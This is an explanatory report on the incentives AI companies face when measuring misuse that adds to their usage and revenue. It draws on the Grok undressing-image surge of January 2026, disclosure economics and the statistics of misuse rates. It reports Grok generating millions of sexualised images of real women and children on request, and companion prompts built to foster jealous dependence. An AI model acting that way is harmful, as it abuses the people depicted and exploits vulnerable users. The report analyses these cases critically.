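# Can AI companies measure misuse honestly when misuse also adds to their revenue?

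## How misuse can add to an AI company's usage and revenue

Companies that sell access to AI models also track abuse of those models. They ban accounts, report illegal images to the authorities and publish some of the totals. They also make money from usage. People pay a monthly fee, pay by the amount of text a model handles, or look at advertisements, and investors value a company partly by how many users it has. Some abuse therefore brings in revenue or makes the company look larger. A company that measured abuse thoroughly could end up with a worse safety record than a careless rival, and could lose income if it acted on what it found.

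In January 2026, misuse added to the use of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. At the time, xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has an account that answers users in public. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and many users then asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Outside estimates of the sexualised share range from 41 to 65 percent.

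On 6 January, in the middle of the flood, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge of traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history. Bier did not mention the images. They cannot explain the whole surge, since US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and major news also brings people to X. The growth in Grok's own use is harder to attribute to that news. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which found that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher on 1–19 January than on the same days of December. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) uses data from another firm, Apptopia, which show Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rising from 12.0 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January. The share was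 1.6 percent a year earlier, so most of the growth came before the scandal, but the January gain was about three times the average monthly gain of 2025. Neither set of figures separates people who came to make undressing images from people who came because Grok was in the news.

On 8 January X began letting only paying subscribers make images through Grok's account. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that non-subscribers who tried got an automatic reply ending “You can subscribe to unlock these features.” A subscription cost $8 a month, and everyone on X could still see the images subscribers made. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that the British prime minister's office called the change “insulting” to victims and said it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called it “the monetisation of abuse”.

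A paywall may reduce the volume a little and make offenders easier to trace, since subscribers had given X a name and payment details. Refuge partly accepted this in its statement. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X said it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

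Both readings fit the facts, because the paywall reduced the number of images and charged for the rest. But it can hardly have mattered as a source of revenue. If it had brought in 100,000 new subscribers at $8 a month, they would have paid $2.4 million in a quarter. X and xAI together took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). If the flood of images helped Musk's companies financially, it probably did so by raising the user numbers that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, was about to show to investors.

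### Terms

*Misuse* is use of an AI service that breaks the law or the provider's rules and can hurt someone, such as using Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph. Providers' rules differ, so what counts as misuse does too. Adult uses of all kinds made up “well over half” of Grok's traffic by June 2026, according to a report covered in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026). The part of that traffic that breaks neither the law nor xAI's rules is not misuse.

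A *harm metric* is a number meant to show how much harm occurs through a service, such as a daily count of the undressed pictures of real people that Grok posts. A *revenue metric* is a number that income, valuation or bonuses depend on, such as Grok's 117 million monthly users, a figure Social Media Today took from SpaceX's filing for investors.

A *self-reported figure* comes from the company it describes. X's yearly risk reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act are also self-reported. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three reports so far mentions Grok and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material a “low risk item”.

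An *enforcement count* is the number of actions a company took, such as the reports xAI sends to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A high count can consist mostly of reports that are of little use. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the center found more than 90 percent of xAI's reports unusable because key information was missing. *Prevalence* is the share of all users, messages or views that involve a given harm, whether or not the company caught it. If 2 in every 1,000 images show an undressed real person, the prevalence is 0.2 percent, even if the company noticed none of them.

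### Which misusers bring in money

Whether misuse adds to revenue depends on who the misuser is and what the company charges for. The table covers four kinds of user: a scammer who drafts fraudulent messages by hand, a spam operator whose software generates text day and night, a person who has grown dependent on an AI companion, and a fake account opened by a program. The dependent user normally breaks no rule, so this case isn't strictly misuse, but the table includes it because the hours that hurt the user also count as usage for the company. The entries are based on how each type of pricing works, not on measurements.

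| | Flat subscription | Payment per token | Advertising | User counts for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | Adds income, unless the card is stolen | Adds a little income | Adds a little income | Adds one user |
| Spam operator | Costs more than it brings in | Adds income with every message | Costs more than it brings in, since software looks at no ads | Adds as many users as it has accounts |
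| Dependent companion user | Adds income month after month; very long chats can eat it up | Adds income through the app that buys the tokens | Adds income with every hour | Adds one user and a great deal of time |
| Fake account | Adds income only if someone pays for it | Costs money if it lives on free credits or stolen cards | Adds ad views of no worth to the advertiser | Adds only to the count |

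Under a flat subscription, the company collects the same fee however many requests a customer sends, but it spends money on computing for each one. A customer who pays *P* a month and sends *n* requests at a cost of *c* each leaves the company with *P* − *nc*. On a $20 plan, assuming each request costs one cent, the company breaks even at 2,000 requests a month. A scammer who writes thirty messages a day sends about 900 a month, which leaves the company with $11. A customer whose program sends 10,000 costs the company $80 more than he pays. Flat pricing therefore gives the company a financial reason to look for heavy automated abuse, but almost none to look for light, careful abuse, which may well do more damage per message. A stolen card changes this calculation, because the real owner disputes the charge and the company has to return the money.

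Subscriptions matter a good deal to xAI. X and xAI had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, Social Media Today reports from the filing, and subscription income grew by $365 million in 2025. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, was by contrast steering business customers toward payment by usage in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). That month some users also found its programming tool, Claude Code, missing from the $20 plan, which the company described as a limited test. Both changes are what one would expect if Anthropic loses money on its heaviest flat-rate users.

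Under usage-based pricing, customers pay per token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. As long as the price of a token is above the cost of producing it, heavy users are profitable, and the spam operator who lost the company $80 on a flat plan becomes one of its better small customers. Model makers can also earn money from dependent users indirectly. If a companion app buys tokens from a model maker, the model maker earns money from every hour of conversation, even though the person is the app's user rather than its own.

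Usage sales also weigh heavily in the numbers that investors look at. Anthropic, according to a line by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews that Willison (2026) quotes, works out its “run-rate revenue”, a projection of yearly income from recent sales, in two parts:

run-rate = 13 × (usage sales of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription income)

A spam ring that spends $100,000 on tokens in those 28 days adds $1.3 million to the run-rate, and banning it removes that amount. But a ring of that size would be hard to overlook. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that business customers bring in roughly 80 percent of revenue and that a little more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year as of April, so the ring would rank among the company's largest accounts. To add substantial revenue without drawing attention, misuse would have to be spread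 across thousands of small accounts or go through a respectable-looking firm that resells access.

Advertisers pay for attention, including attention to abuse. X sells ads in the feed where Grok posts its pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a post with more than 27 million views from June 2025, when users were already flagging that Grok undressed women on request. X could sell ads beside both the abuse and the outrage about it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, so the same incentive now applies to chatbots. A dependent user who talks for three hours a night sees more ads than one who asks for a recipe. Scammers add more to ad revenue by buying ads than by viewing them, and Meta has earned a good deal from selling ads to them. This part of the argument fits Anthropic poorly, since its growth is mostly corporate, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*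 points out, and none of it comes from consumer advertising.

A high user count can be valuable to a company before it brings in any revenue. In the spring of 2026 SpaceX was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.75 trillion, and Grok's user numbers were part of the case for growth. A fake account or a scammer adds as much to a count of monthly users as a legitimate user does. Measures of time spent give more weight to users who are dependent on the product. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had repeatedly championed a metric called “user active seconds” in meetings at xAI. The reporters also obtained the company's instructions for its AI companions, one of which was told to expect the user's “UNDIVIDED ADORATION” and to be extremely jealous. If someone cannot stop talking to such a character, user active seconds would measure the harm fairly well. For most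 of 2025, the team in charge of preventing major harms at xAI had two or three members.

Prosecutors in Paris told the US authorities in March 2026 that someone may have stirred up the deepfake controversy deliberately, to raise the value of X and xAI before the share sale, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. By May they had opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X over child sexual abuse images, deepfakes and other matters, according to *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk* (Davies, 2026). The suspicion is unproven, and the income figures give it little support. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, an average of $800 million a quarter, and $818 million in the quarter of the deepfake flood. Advertising is usually weak after Christmas,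 so the underlying growth may have been somewhat better than 2 percent. Downloads jumped but revenue barely rose, so a gain could have come through the valuation instead, though nobody outside the company can say how much of the $1.75 trillion price depended on Grok's users.

### What makes misuse expensive

Computing is the most immediate cost. As criticism of the images mounted, Musk wrote that heavy growth in usage was slowing Grok's responses and that xAI was bringing more computers online. Until 8 January, most of those users could use the feature for free. SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Data centres and training new models presumably account for most of the loss, but a company losing that much does not benefit from millions of free pictures unless the people who make them later subscribe or their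 usage impresses investors.

Fake accounts can cost a company more than the computing they use. A rival can open them in bulk, put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The accounts may pay full price for every token and look like excellent customers in the short term, but the rival gets a cheap copy of the company's main asset. AI companies probably have less reason to tolerate this than any other form of misuse, because they are the victims.

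Misuse can also reduce revenue by driving away business customers. A scammer on a $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year, so losing one business customer that spends $1 million a year cancels out the revenue from more than 4,000 scammers. This gives a company that earns four fifths of its revenue from businesses a strong reason to keep scammers off its service. The reason is weaker for xAI, which gets much more of its revenue from consumers. And a bank that buys an AI service reacts to the misuse it hears about, so it gives the company more reason to prevent scandals than misuse in general.

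Lawsuits and regulatory action can cost a company far more than it earned from the misuse. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to the WIRED report *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The sum also covers other disputes, but it exceeds the year's growth in subscription income. The Jerusalem Post reports that SpaceX also told investors in the share-sale filing that inquiries into such images could shut it out of some markets, and that this had already happened.

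In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, also sued over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Virginia alleges that the company saw “a market opportunity for more profits” in letting users make them. X said that the offenders had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, which it had promptly tightened. No court has yet decided who is right. Virginia's claim bears closely on this report's question, and a trial could make internal usage figures public.

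Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it for misleading them, which is why companies list so many risks when they file to sell shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus of October 2026 warned that people could use its models for “malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks”, and that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. These pressures push a company to admit that misuse exists, but much less to disclose how much there is, because a general warning already gives some protection against later claims. Public investors also want growth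 every quarter, and Kantrowitz expects that to make it harder for AI companies to hold back sexual companions when earnings would otherwise disappoint.

### When a harm metric is also a revenue metric

For any one unit of misuse, whether an image, a token, an hour or an account, the company's gain is roughly

*p* + *v* − *c* − *L*

where *p* is what the company collects for the unit, *v* is what the unit adds to the company's value in investors' eyes, *c* is the computing cost, and *L* is the loss to expect later from lawsuits, regulators and departing customers. For a free Grok picture in the first week of January, *p* was close to zero and *v* may have been positive.

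A harm metric is also a revenue metric only if the same event counts toward both. The tokens a spammer buys count toward both, as does the time a dependent user spends with an AI companion. When a model refuses an image request, the company doesn't sell an image, but the person who made the request still counts as an active user that day.

The gain also has to be positive over the period in which managers and investors judge the company. This is more likely because *p* and *v* arrive immediately, while *L* can take most of a year. For example, the images appeared in January, SpaceX presented its user numbers to investors in the spring, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

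Banning a misuser reduces a company's revenue only if the ban keeps them out. If a banned spammer comes back the next morning with a new account and a new card, the company loses no revenue. It can ban the same spammer every week and report fifty-two enforcement actions a year while still collecting the spammer's payments.

Measuring misuse changes *L*, because *L* depends on what outsiders can prove. If a company keeps a careful record of how many people it helped to harm and how early it knew, plaintiffs can use that record as strong evidence, whereas a company that never counted can say that it did not know. Measuring does not change *p* or *c*, and it changes *v* only if investors see the count.

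## When a company gains by measuring and reporting the harm it causes

Silence can also cost a company money. If customers suspect that it is hiding a bad misuse figure, they may assume the worst and buy elsewhere. The company would then do better to publish the figure, even if it is unflattering. Economists developed this argument for ordinary products around 1980, and much of the later work on voluntary disclosure has tried to explain why companies still withhold information.

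### Why customers may punish silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. Customers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller may leave off the label but may not lie. If a label promises at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Customers assume that a box with no label is empty, so the seller prints the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. A buyer who can tell that the salesman is withholding something assumes that it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

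Suppose three AI companies have measured their misuse and found 1, 5 and 9 harmful conversations per 1,000. Business customers know that all three have measured, but not what they found, and a company loses $1 million in sales for each harmful conversation per 1,000 that customers expect it to have. If no company publishes its rate, customers assume that each has the average rate, 5. The company with a rate of 1 therefore gains $4 million by publishing. Once it does, customers know that the other two average 7, so the company with a rate of 5, which had nothing to gain before, now gains $2 million by publishing too. Customers can then correctly infer that the last company's rate is 9, so it neither gains nor loses by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

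Grossman explicitly requires that the seller's statements be true and easy to check afterwards, like the weight of a diamond, and that customers know the seller has the information. A doctor's claim to be “the best ulcer doctor in the world” doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody can say what “best” means. An AI company's claim that its service is safe has the same problem. A misuse rate is better because it is at least a number, but outsiders can't recount the conversations, and the company decides which ones are harmful.

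The example also assumes that customers dislike misuse. A bank choosing an AI supplier presumably does, but the people who used Grok in January 2026 to undress women in photographs did not, and those women were not customers who could stop buying. Fear of losing customers should therefore push Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, toward disclosure more strongly than it pushes xAI.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether a company has looked

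Unravelling stops early if a silent company may have no figure, because companies with bad figures can then keep quiet and pass for ones that have none. This explanation goes back to Dye (1985), who asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold forecasts and other information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings.

Suppose there are six companies, two with each of the rates above, and one company in each pair has measured its rate, but customers can't tell which. The companies that measured 1 and 5 publish. The company that measured 9 stays silent, as do the three that never measured, whose true rates are 1, 5 and 9. These four average 6, so customers assume 6 for each. The company that found 9 gains $3 million by hiding it. Each company that never measured loses $1 million, because customers would assume 5 if they knew it hadn't measured.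 If nine in ten companies had measured, customers would assume 8 for the silent ones, and hiding a 9 would gain only $1 million. An outsider who can establish that a company has measured, even without seeing the result, therefore greatly reduces what the company can gain by staying silent.

AI companies can't easily claim ignorance of misuse, because the conversations pass through their own computers and they can have a model classify a sample of them. The maker of a new drug, by contrast, may have to wait years for side effects to appear. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied firms for which testing is free. According to a summary in Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, such firms always test and disclose, even though no law requires them to. But this result depends on customers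 knowing that testing is cheap, and few buyers of AI services know what it costs to measure misuse.

A law that makes companies publish whatever they find can discourage them from measuring at all. In the six-company example, a company that has not yet measured would gain $5 million from measuring if its rate is 1 and $1 million if it is 5. If the rate is 9, the company keeps quiet and loses nothing. The average gain is $2 million, so any company that can measure for less than that will do so. If the law requires publication and companies obey, customers no longer suspect a silent company of hiding a bad result, so they assume its rate is 5. A company that measures then gains $4 million if its rate is 1, gains nothing if it is 5, and loses $4 million if it is 9. The average gain is zero, so a company that has to pay for the measurement will not measure.

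In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, measuring still has some value under a duty to publish, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price, but it always has less value than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra testing under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the results that firms withhold. They also find that the choice of rule makes no difference if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, because customers who expect full compensation stop caring about the risk. Victims of AI misuse have little prospect of full compensation, since someone who loses money to a scam message, for example, will rarely know which model wrote it.

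Heavier penalties for hiding results do not solve the problem by themselves. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) found that if sellers who withhold bad news must compensate buyers in proportion to what they overpaid, raising the compensation can even lead sellers to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more when a seller has disclosed nothing, which gives sellers more reason to stay silent. The effect depends on weak enforcement. If investigators detect one case in five, hiding bad news remains profitable until damages exceed five times the overpayment. A fine that goes to the government shouldn't have this side effect, since it gives buyers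 no reason to pay more.

A duty to measure would address the problem more directly. Polinsky and Shavell leave it out because the state cannot observe what testing would cost each firm. That objection is weaker for AI misuse, where a regulator could require every large company to classify the same number of sampled conversations.

Real markets don't look fully unravelled. Advertisements carry little hard information about quality, even though penalties for false advertising would make it believable, and governments have felt the need to make many disclosures compulsory. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey that draws on evidence from health care, education and finance, treats why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as one of the main questions for theory.

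### When reporting costs less than hiding

A company also has to decide whether to report harm to the authorities. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models this choice. Someone who has done harm can report it and pay a penalty *r* for sure, or say nothing and face a larger penalty *s* with probability *p*. A person who cares only about the average penalty reports if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. If the authorities catch one offender in five, the penalty after a report can be at most a fifth of the penalty without one for this person to report.

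Kaplow and Shavell's offender keeps whatever the harmful act brought in. An AI company that reports a group of paying misusers will normally have to stop serving them as well, so its condition needs another term:

*r* + *L* ≤ *p* × *s*

Here *L* is the income the company gives up by reporting, and *p* is the chance that someone finds out if it stays silent. (In the formula for the company's gain from misuse, *p* was a price and *L* a later loss.)

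Suppose a company discovers a network of scammers using several thousand accounts. If it reports them, it will pay $2 million and lose $1 million in income. If it hides them, it has a 50 percent chance of being found out and paying a $10 million penalty. Reporting costs $3 million and hiding costs $5 million on average, so the company reports. Now suppose the network brings in $4 million and the chance of discovery is only 20 percent. Reporting then costs $6 million and hiding costs $2 million on average, so the company hides the network. Meta's staff made a similar comparison when they weighed likely fines against income from scam advertising.

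The table shows how one or more reforms would change the case in which the company hides the network. The amounts are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Reform | What changes | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 | 2 | Hides |
| Waive the penalty for companies that report | *r* falls from 2 to 0 | 4 | 2 | Hides |
| Leave suspected misusers out of bonuses and investor figures | *L* falls from 4 to 1, as managers see it | 3 | 2 | Hides |
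| Double the penalty for hiding | *s* rises from 10 to 20 | 6 | 4 | Hides |
| Waive the one penalty and double the other | *r* falls to 0, *s* rises to 20 | 4 | 4 | Just reports |
| Give outside inspectors access to records | *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | 6 | 7 | Reports |

With other amounts, a different reform might work best. But whatever the amounts, leniency fails if *L* alone is greater than *p* × *s*, because the company will then hide the misuse even when the authorities waive the whole penalty. In the example, the authorities would have to pay the company $2 million to come forward. Inspection raises *p* only if inspectors report what they see, and an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, found that this depends on who chooses and pays the inspectors.

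Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that when harms differ in severity, the authorities should most often inspect those who report no harm, and need not inspect those who admit to the worst. Applied to AI, this would mean that regulators most often inspect the company that reports the least misuse. Public pressure tends to fall instead on companies that report a lot of it.

The evidence from actual law enforcement is weaker than the theory. Kaplow and Shavell note that firms frequently report environmental and safety violations, and that US law pressures them to. Under the federal statute on hazardous substances, a company that fails to report a release can face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. But they judge that the incentives are often weak, because authorities reduce the penalty only modestly for firms that report, even when a firm that stays silent is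 far from certain to be caught. These observations support the idea that companies respond to penalties for silence. They are little help in judging how complete the reports are, since nobody can easily count the violations that firms didn't report.

### Four predictions

If AI companies respond to these incentives, they can be expected to often avoid looking for misuse that brings in money, define it narrowly, act on it only when they are very sure, and publish selectively. Each of these habits also has an innocent explanation. The most informative comparison is therefore between how a single company handles misuse that brings in money, such as scammers on a monthly plan, and misuse that costs it money, such as a rival copying its model, because a real shortage of staff or good tools should affect both.

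A company will avoid looking for harm if finding it would leave the company worse off. In the case of the hidden scam network, suppose a court would fine the company only $5 million if it never knew about the scammers. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, ignorance costs $1 million on average, compared with $2 million for finding the network and hiding it and $6 million for finding and reporting it, so the company does best if it never searches. xAI's team of two or three people for preventing major harms fits this prediction, but the team's size could also reflect a young company in a hurry. If a company regularly measured how common profitable misuse was, that would be evidence against the prediction, especially if it began before a scandal or a legal duty forced it to. Ignorance would lose its advantage if courts punished a failure to look as severely as hiding.

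Narrow definitions let a company report a low number without lying. Grossman's apple seller can't do this, because everyone agrees on what an apple is. An AI company can count only scams that a victim has reported, or only images that a court would call illegal, and still publish only true figures. Twitter had similar freedom when it estimated bots, since it also defined the group of users in which it counted them. Narrowness alone proves little, because a narrow definition can make counting more reliable. A definition is suspicious when it leaves out the misusers who pay. A company that adopted an outsider's definition, or widened its own and accepted a worse figure, would be evidence against the prediction.

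A company's *enforcement threshold* is how sure it must be of a violation before it acts, and the theory predicts a higher threshold for paid accounts. Suppose an account brings in $240 a year, and leaving a real scammer in place costs the company an average of $300 a year in complaints and legal risk. A ban loses the $240 whether or not the customer is guilty, so the company gains from it only if it is more than 80 percent sure. If a scammer cost the company $2,400 a year, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. The company would ban a free account that brings in nothing at the first suspicion. Companies can fairly answer that a wrongful ban does more damage to a customer who depends on the service for work, but this is equally true of customers with free accounts who depend on it just as much. The prediction would be wrong if companies applied the same threshold to paid and free accounts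 that posed the same danger, after allowing for the harm of wrongful bans.

Milgrom's model also predicts selective publication. If a buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. If a company measures ten kinds of misuse and publishes three rates, of 1, 2 and 2 per 1,000, a careful reader should therefore assume that each of the other seven is at least 2. But readers can do this only if they know that the company measured ten, and it need not tell them. Enforcement counts suit selective publication because a large number of banned accounts looks like diligence even when misuse is growing faster than the bans. Readers could easily recognise a company that didn't select its figures this way, because it would announce in advance which rates it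 would publish and keep publishing them after a bad year.

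## How a misuse rate is calculated and how choices change it

Suppose a million people use an AI company's chatbot each week, and 1,500 of them use it to write scam messages. The true misuse rate is 0.15 percent, but the company doesn't know that and has to estimate it. Its staff must define a scam, decide what to count, draw a sample, run a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless), check the classifier's work by hand, divide by a total and publish the result. At each step, they can make a choice that lowers the published rate without stopping any of the scammers.

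### Definition, unit and sample

The company could count everyone who uses the chatbot to draft a message meant to cheat someone out of money, or only those who tell the chatbot they are doing so. If 600 of the 1,500 say so, the narrower definition leaves out 900 scammers and lowers the rate to 0.06 percent. The company could defend this choice because a text about a late payment might come from a real bank, and reviewers would disagree about how to classify it.

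A misuse rate can be calculated per message, user, account or view. Suppose each of the million users sends 20 messages a week, and each scammer sends 4 that a reader would recognise as part of a scam. Then 6,000 of the 20 million messages are harmful, or 0.03 percent, which is a fifth of the rate per user. Rates per message are usually lower because one bad message is enough to make someone a harmful user, while that person's ordinary messages still count as harmless. Rates per view, which social media companies use, give more weight to posts that more people saw. An AI company has no good equivalent of views for a scam message because it can't see how many people its customer sends the message to.

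A company that counts in small units can also miss harm altogether. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some risks emerge only across separate conversations, when a request that looks harmless follows an earlier sign of bad intent. A company that classifies one message at a time will count such a request as harmless.

The misuse rate depends on which conversations the company samples and when. The company might leave out business customers whose contracts keep their chats private, or languages that its classifier handles badly. If misuse is more common in those conversations, leaving them out lowers the rate. Timing can also lower it. A sample of Grok's images from Christmas week 2025 would have missed nearly all of the surge in misuse that began on 31 December.

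The estimate also varies by chance. If a company samples 10,000 users at random and finds 15 scammers, it estimates a rate of 0.15 percent, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.08 to 0.25 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). A company that drew five such samples and published only the lowest estimate would typically report about 0.1 percent. With 1,500 scammers in a sample of a million users, the range narrows to between 0.142 and 0.158 percent, though a larger sample doesn't correct for a classifier's mistakes.

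### What a classifier misses and what it flags by mistake

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful cases that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Together with the true rate they determine what the company will observe:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the harmful cases the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. The table applies the formula to the million users for two possible detectors.

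| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Scammers flagged, out of 1,500 | 1,350 | 750 |
| Harmless users flagged, out of 998,500 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Observed rate | about 0.235% | about 0.085% |

Detector A gives a rate almost three times as high as detector B for the same users in the same week. The two could be the same program at different settings. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone decides how high the score must be before a case counts. If the company raises that threshold, the observed rate falls because the program flags fewer innocent people and misses more scammers.

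A company that knows its detector's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. Epidemiologists, who have the same problem with medical tests, call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.00235 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899 for detector A and (0.00085 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.4999 for detector B, and both come to 0.15 percent. If the company applies the correction honestly, the choice of detector no longer matters much.

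To make this correction, the company has to know the error rates very precisely. If it tests detector A on 10,000 conversations that people have already judged harmless, and the detector wrongly flags 10, the estimated specificity is 99.9 percent. Because of chance, though, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 99.82 to 99.95 percent. Across that range, the formula gives corrected rates from 0.06 to 0.21 percent. It gives a negative number if the observed rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms. For rare kinds of misuse, a company can therefore report a lower rate by choosing a low specificity from the plausible range, and few readers would notice.

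Classifier errors can also make misuse look far more common than it is. Even a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would wrongly flag nearly 10,000 of the million users and give an observed rate of 1.13 percent, more than seven times the true rate. An outside researcher who runs such a detector over public chats and publishes the raw result will badly overstate misuse.

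### Hand checks, denominators and publication

People who read the conversations can correct the classifier, but the result depends on which conversations they read. Reading only what the classifier flagged takes the least work. With detector B, the reviewers would go through 850 users, clear the 100 innocent ones and report 750 scammers, or 0.075 percent. All 750 would be real cases, but the rate would be half the true one because nobody looked for the scammers the detector missed. To find those, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 1,330 unflagged users for each scammer they caught. That is a lot of work, and human readers are already scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

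The rate also depends on how reviewers are instructed to label content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09 to 0.11 percent of views in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06 to 0.07 percent. According to Meta, the rate rose because better training and workflow changes altered how reviewers labelled the sample. If that is right, the labelling change raised the published rate by about half while users saw much the same content as before. Meta accepted a worse figure after improving its method, which counts in its favour. A labelling change that lowered the rate would be just as easy to make, and harder to detect if the company didn't explain it.

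The denominator is the total that the company divides by. In the scam example, counting 500,000 harmless fake accounts as users would lower the rate from 0.15 to 0.10 percent. Meta's figures for wrongful removals show how much the denominator can matter. Meta reported in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the following half-year, gives enforcement precision, the share of actions that were right, as about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. That means about 8 or 9 in every 100 actions were mistakes. The periods differ, but both figures can be true of the same moderators, because the denominator of the first includes billions of posts that nobody considered removing. Some published figures, such as Anthropic's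 counts of banned accounts, have no denominator.

When the company publishes its rate, it can leave out the range, report only an improvement, or say "less than 0.1 percent" without giving the definition. But most of the understatement may come from the earlier choices. Suppose the company counts only the 600 scammers who state their purpose, detector B finds half of them, and reviewers remove the false alarms. The company then divides the remaining 300 by 1.5 million accounts. It can truthfully report finding open scamming in 0.02 percent of accounts, although scammers make up 0.15 percent of the people who use its service.

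### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published a set of such rates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. They measure distress rather than misuse, since telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts breaks no rule. But in both cases the company has to find rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones, so it faces the same choices. The number of people in the table assumes 800 million weekly users, a total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently given.

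| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For psychosis and mania, the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. This would happen if, for example, the average user sent 21 messages a week and each affected user sent three that showed signs of illness. OpenAI rounded the rate per message to one significant digit, so the real ratio could be from about 4 to 15. A company that wanted to sound reassuring would quote the share of messages, while a critic would quote the number of people affected, 560,000. OpenAI published both percentages but left readers to work out the number of people.

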